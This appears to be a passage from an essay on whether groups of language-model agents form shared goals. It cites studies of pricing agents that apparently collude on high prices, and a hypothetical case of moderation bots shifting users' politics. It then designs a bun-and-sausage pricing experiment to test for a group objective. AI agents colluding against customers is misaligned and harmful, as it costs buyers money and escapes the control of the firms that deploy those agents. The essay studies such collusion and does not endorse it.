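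Ashery and colleagues traced how this happened in a version with only two letters. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, chose M next in 85% of cases. An agent that had played Q and then M, and also failed both times, chose Q next in only 45%. So the individual agents did favour M, but only after certain histories. Testing them one at a time with empty memories would miss this bias, which is a strong argument for testing groups, but the bias doesn't show that the population was aiming for M.

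*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that such collective biases change non-linearly with group size. Results from a market with two sellers may therefore not hold in one with fifty.

Reports on the risks of multi-agent systems take the possibility of group goals seriously. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* compares such systems to a termite colony. It makes little sense to say that one termite has the goal of building a mound, but ascribing that goal to the colony helps predict a good deal of what it does. The report also gives a hypothetical example of moderation bots that together shift users' political views, although each one only tries to increase engagement or filter content. These examples are a reason to watch for group goals, but the report identifies no actual case among agents powered by language models. The market and fishery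 experiments haven't clearly shown one since.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that failures can emerge from interactions that no single organisation controls. This could apply to two shops with ordinary pricing agents, because neither shop can change how the other's agent responds. The warning holds whether or not the agents share an aim. Reid and colleagues use words such as "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying intent.

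Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm consumers whatever process produces them, and that authorities can't verify how human executives reason either. They are right that the decision to act shouldn't depend on the group's aims, because a customer who pays $1.90 loses the same amount in every row of the table.

The cause still matters for choosing a remedy. Replacing one of Cahyono's two colluders left the other's habit intact, but wiping both colluders' memories ended it. In the pricing pilot, replacing a seller pushed prices up. An authority that only measured prices could not predict these results.

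### An experiment that would count in favour

If sellers gave up profit to benefit the group when they faced no threat of retaliation, that would be evidence of a group objective, provided the experiment also ruled out habit, miscalculation and a general tendency to help others.

The experiment could start with two sellers running models from different developers, each instructed to maximise its own firm's profit. They would compete in the usual logit market for 300 periods to give a group objective time to form. The experimenter would then announce a single final period in a new market, where one seller offers hot-dog buns and the other sausages. Neither product costs anything to make, and customers always buy one of each. If the two prices total T dollars, 120 − 10T customers buy. The bun seller knows this formula, and the experimenter has already fixed the sausage price at $3.

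| Bun price | Customers | Bun profit | Sausage profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | 60 | $180.00 | $180.00 | $360.00 |
| $4.50 | 45 | $202.50 | $135.00 | $337.50 |

The bun seller's own profit is highest at $4.50, but the two firms' combined profit is highest when it charges $3, because a more expensive bun also reduces the other firm's sausage sales. General advice to keep prices high would therefore move the seller away from $3. Since the sausage price is already fixed and there is no later period, neither a leaning the two sellers share nor fear of a price war could explain a bun price of $3.

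A mistake or simple generosity could still explain the bun seller's choice. To test this, the experimenter should copy the run and give the bun seller the same choice three times, changing only who receives the sausage profit.

| What guides the bun seller | Nobody receives it | A stranger receives it | Its rival of 300 periods receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own profit | $4.50 | $4.50 | $4.50 |
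| Generosity to anyone | $4.50 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Miscalculation | Same wrong price | Same wrong price | Same wrong price |
| Group objective | $4.50 | $4.50 | $3.00 |

Loyalty from one seller would not show that the two share an aim, so the experimenter would also have to swap the roles, then repeat everything with different wordings and other pairs of models. A negative result would not fully rule out a shared aim, since the sellers might have a narrower one, such as keeping prices high in their original market. But if both sellers charged $3 when their old rival would benefit and $4.50 when a stranger would, a shared aim would explain their prices, while the instruction to maximise their own profit would not.
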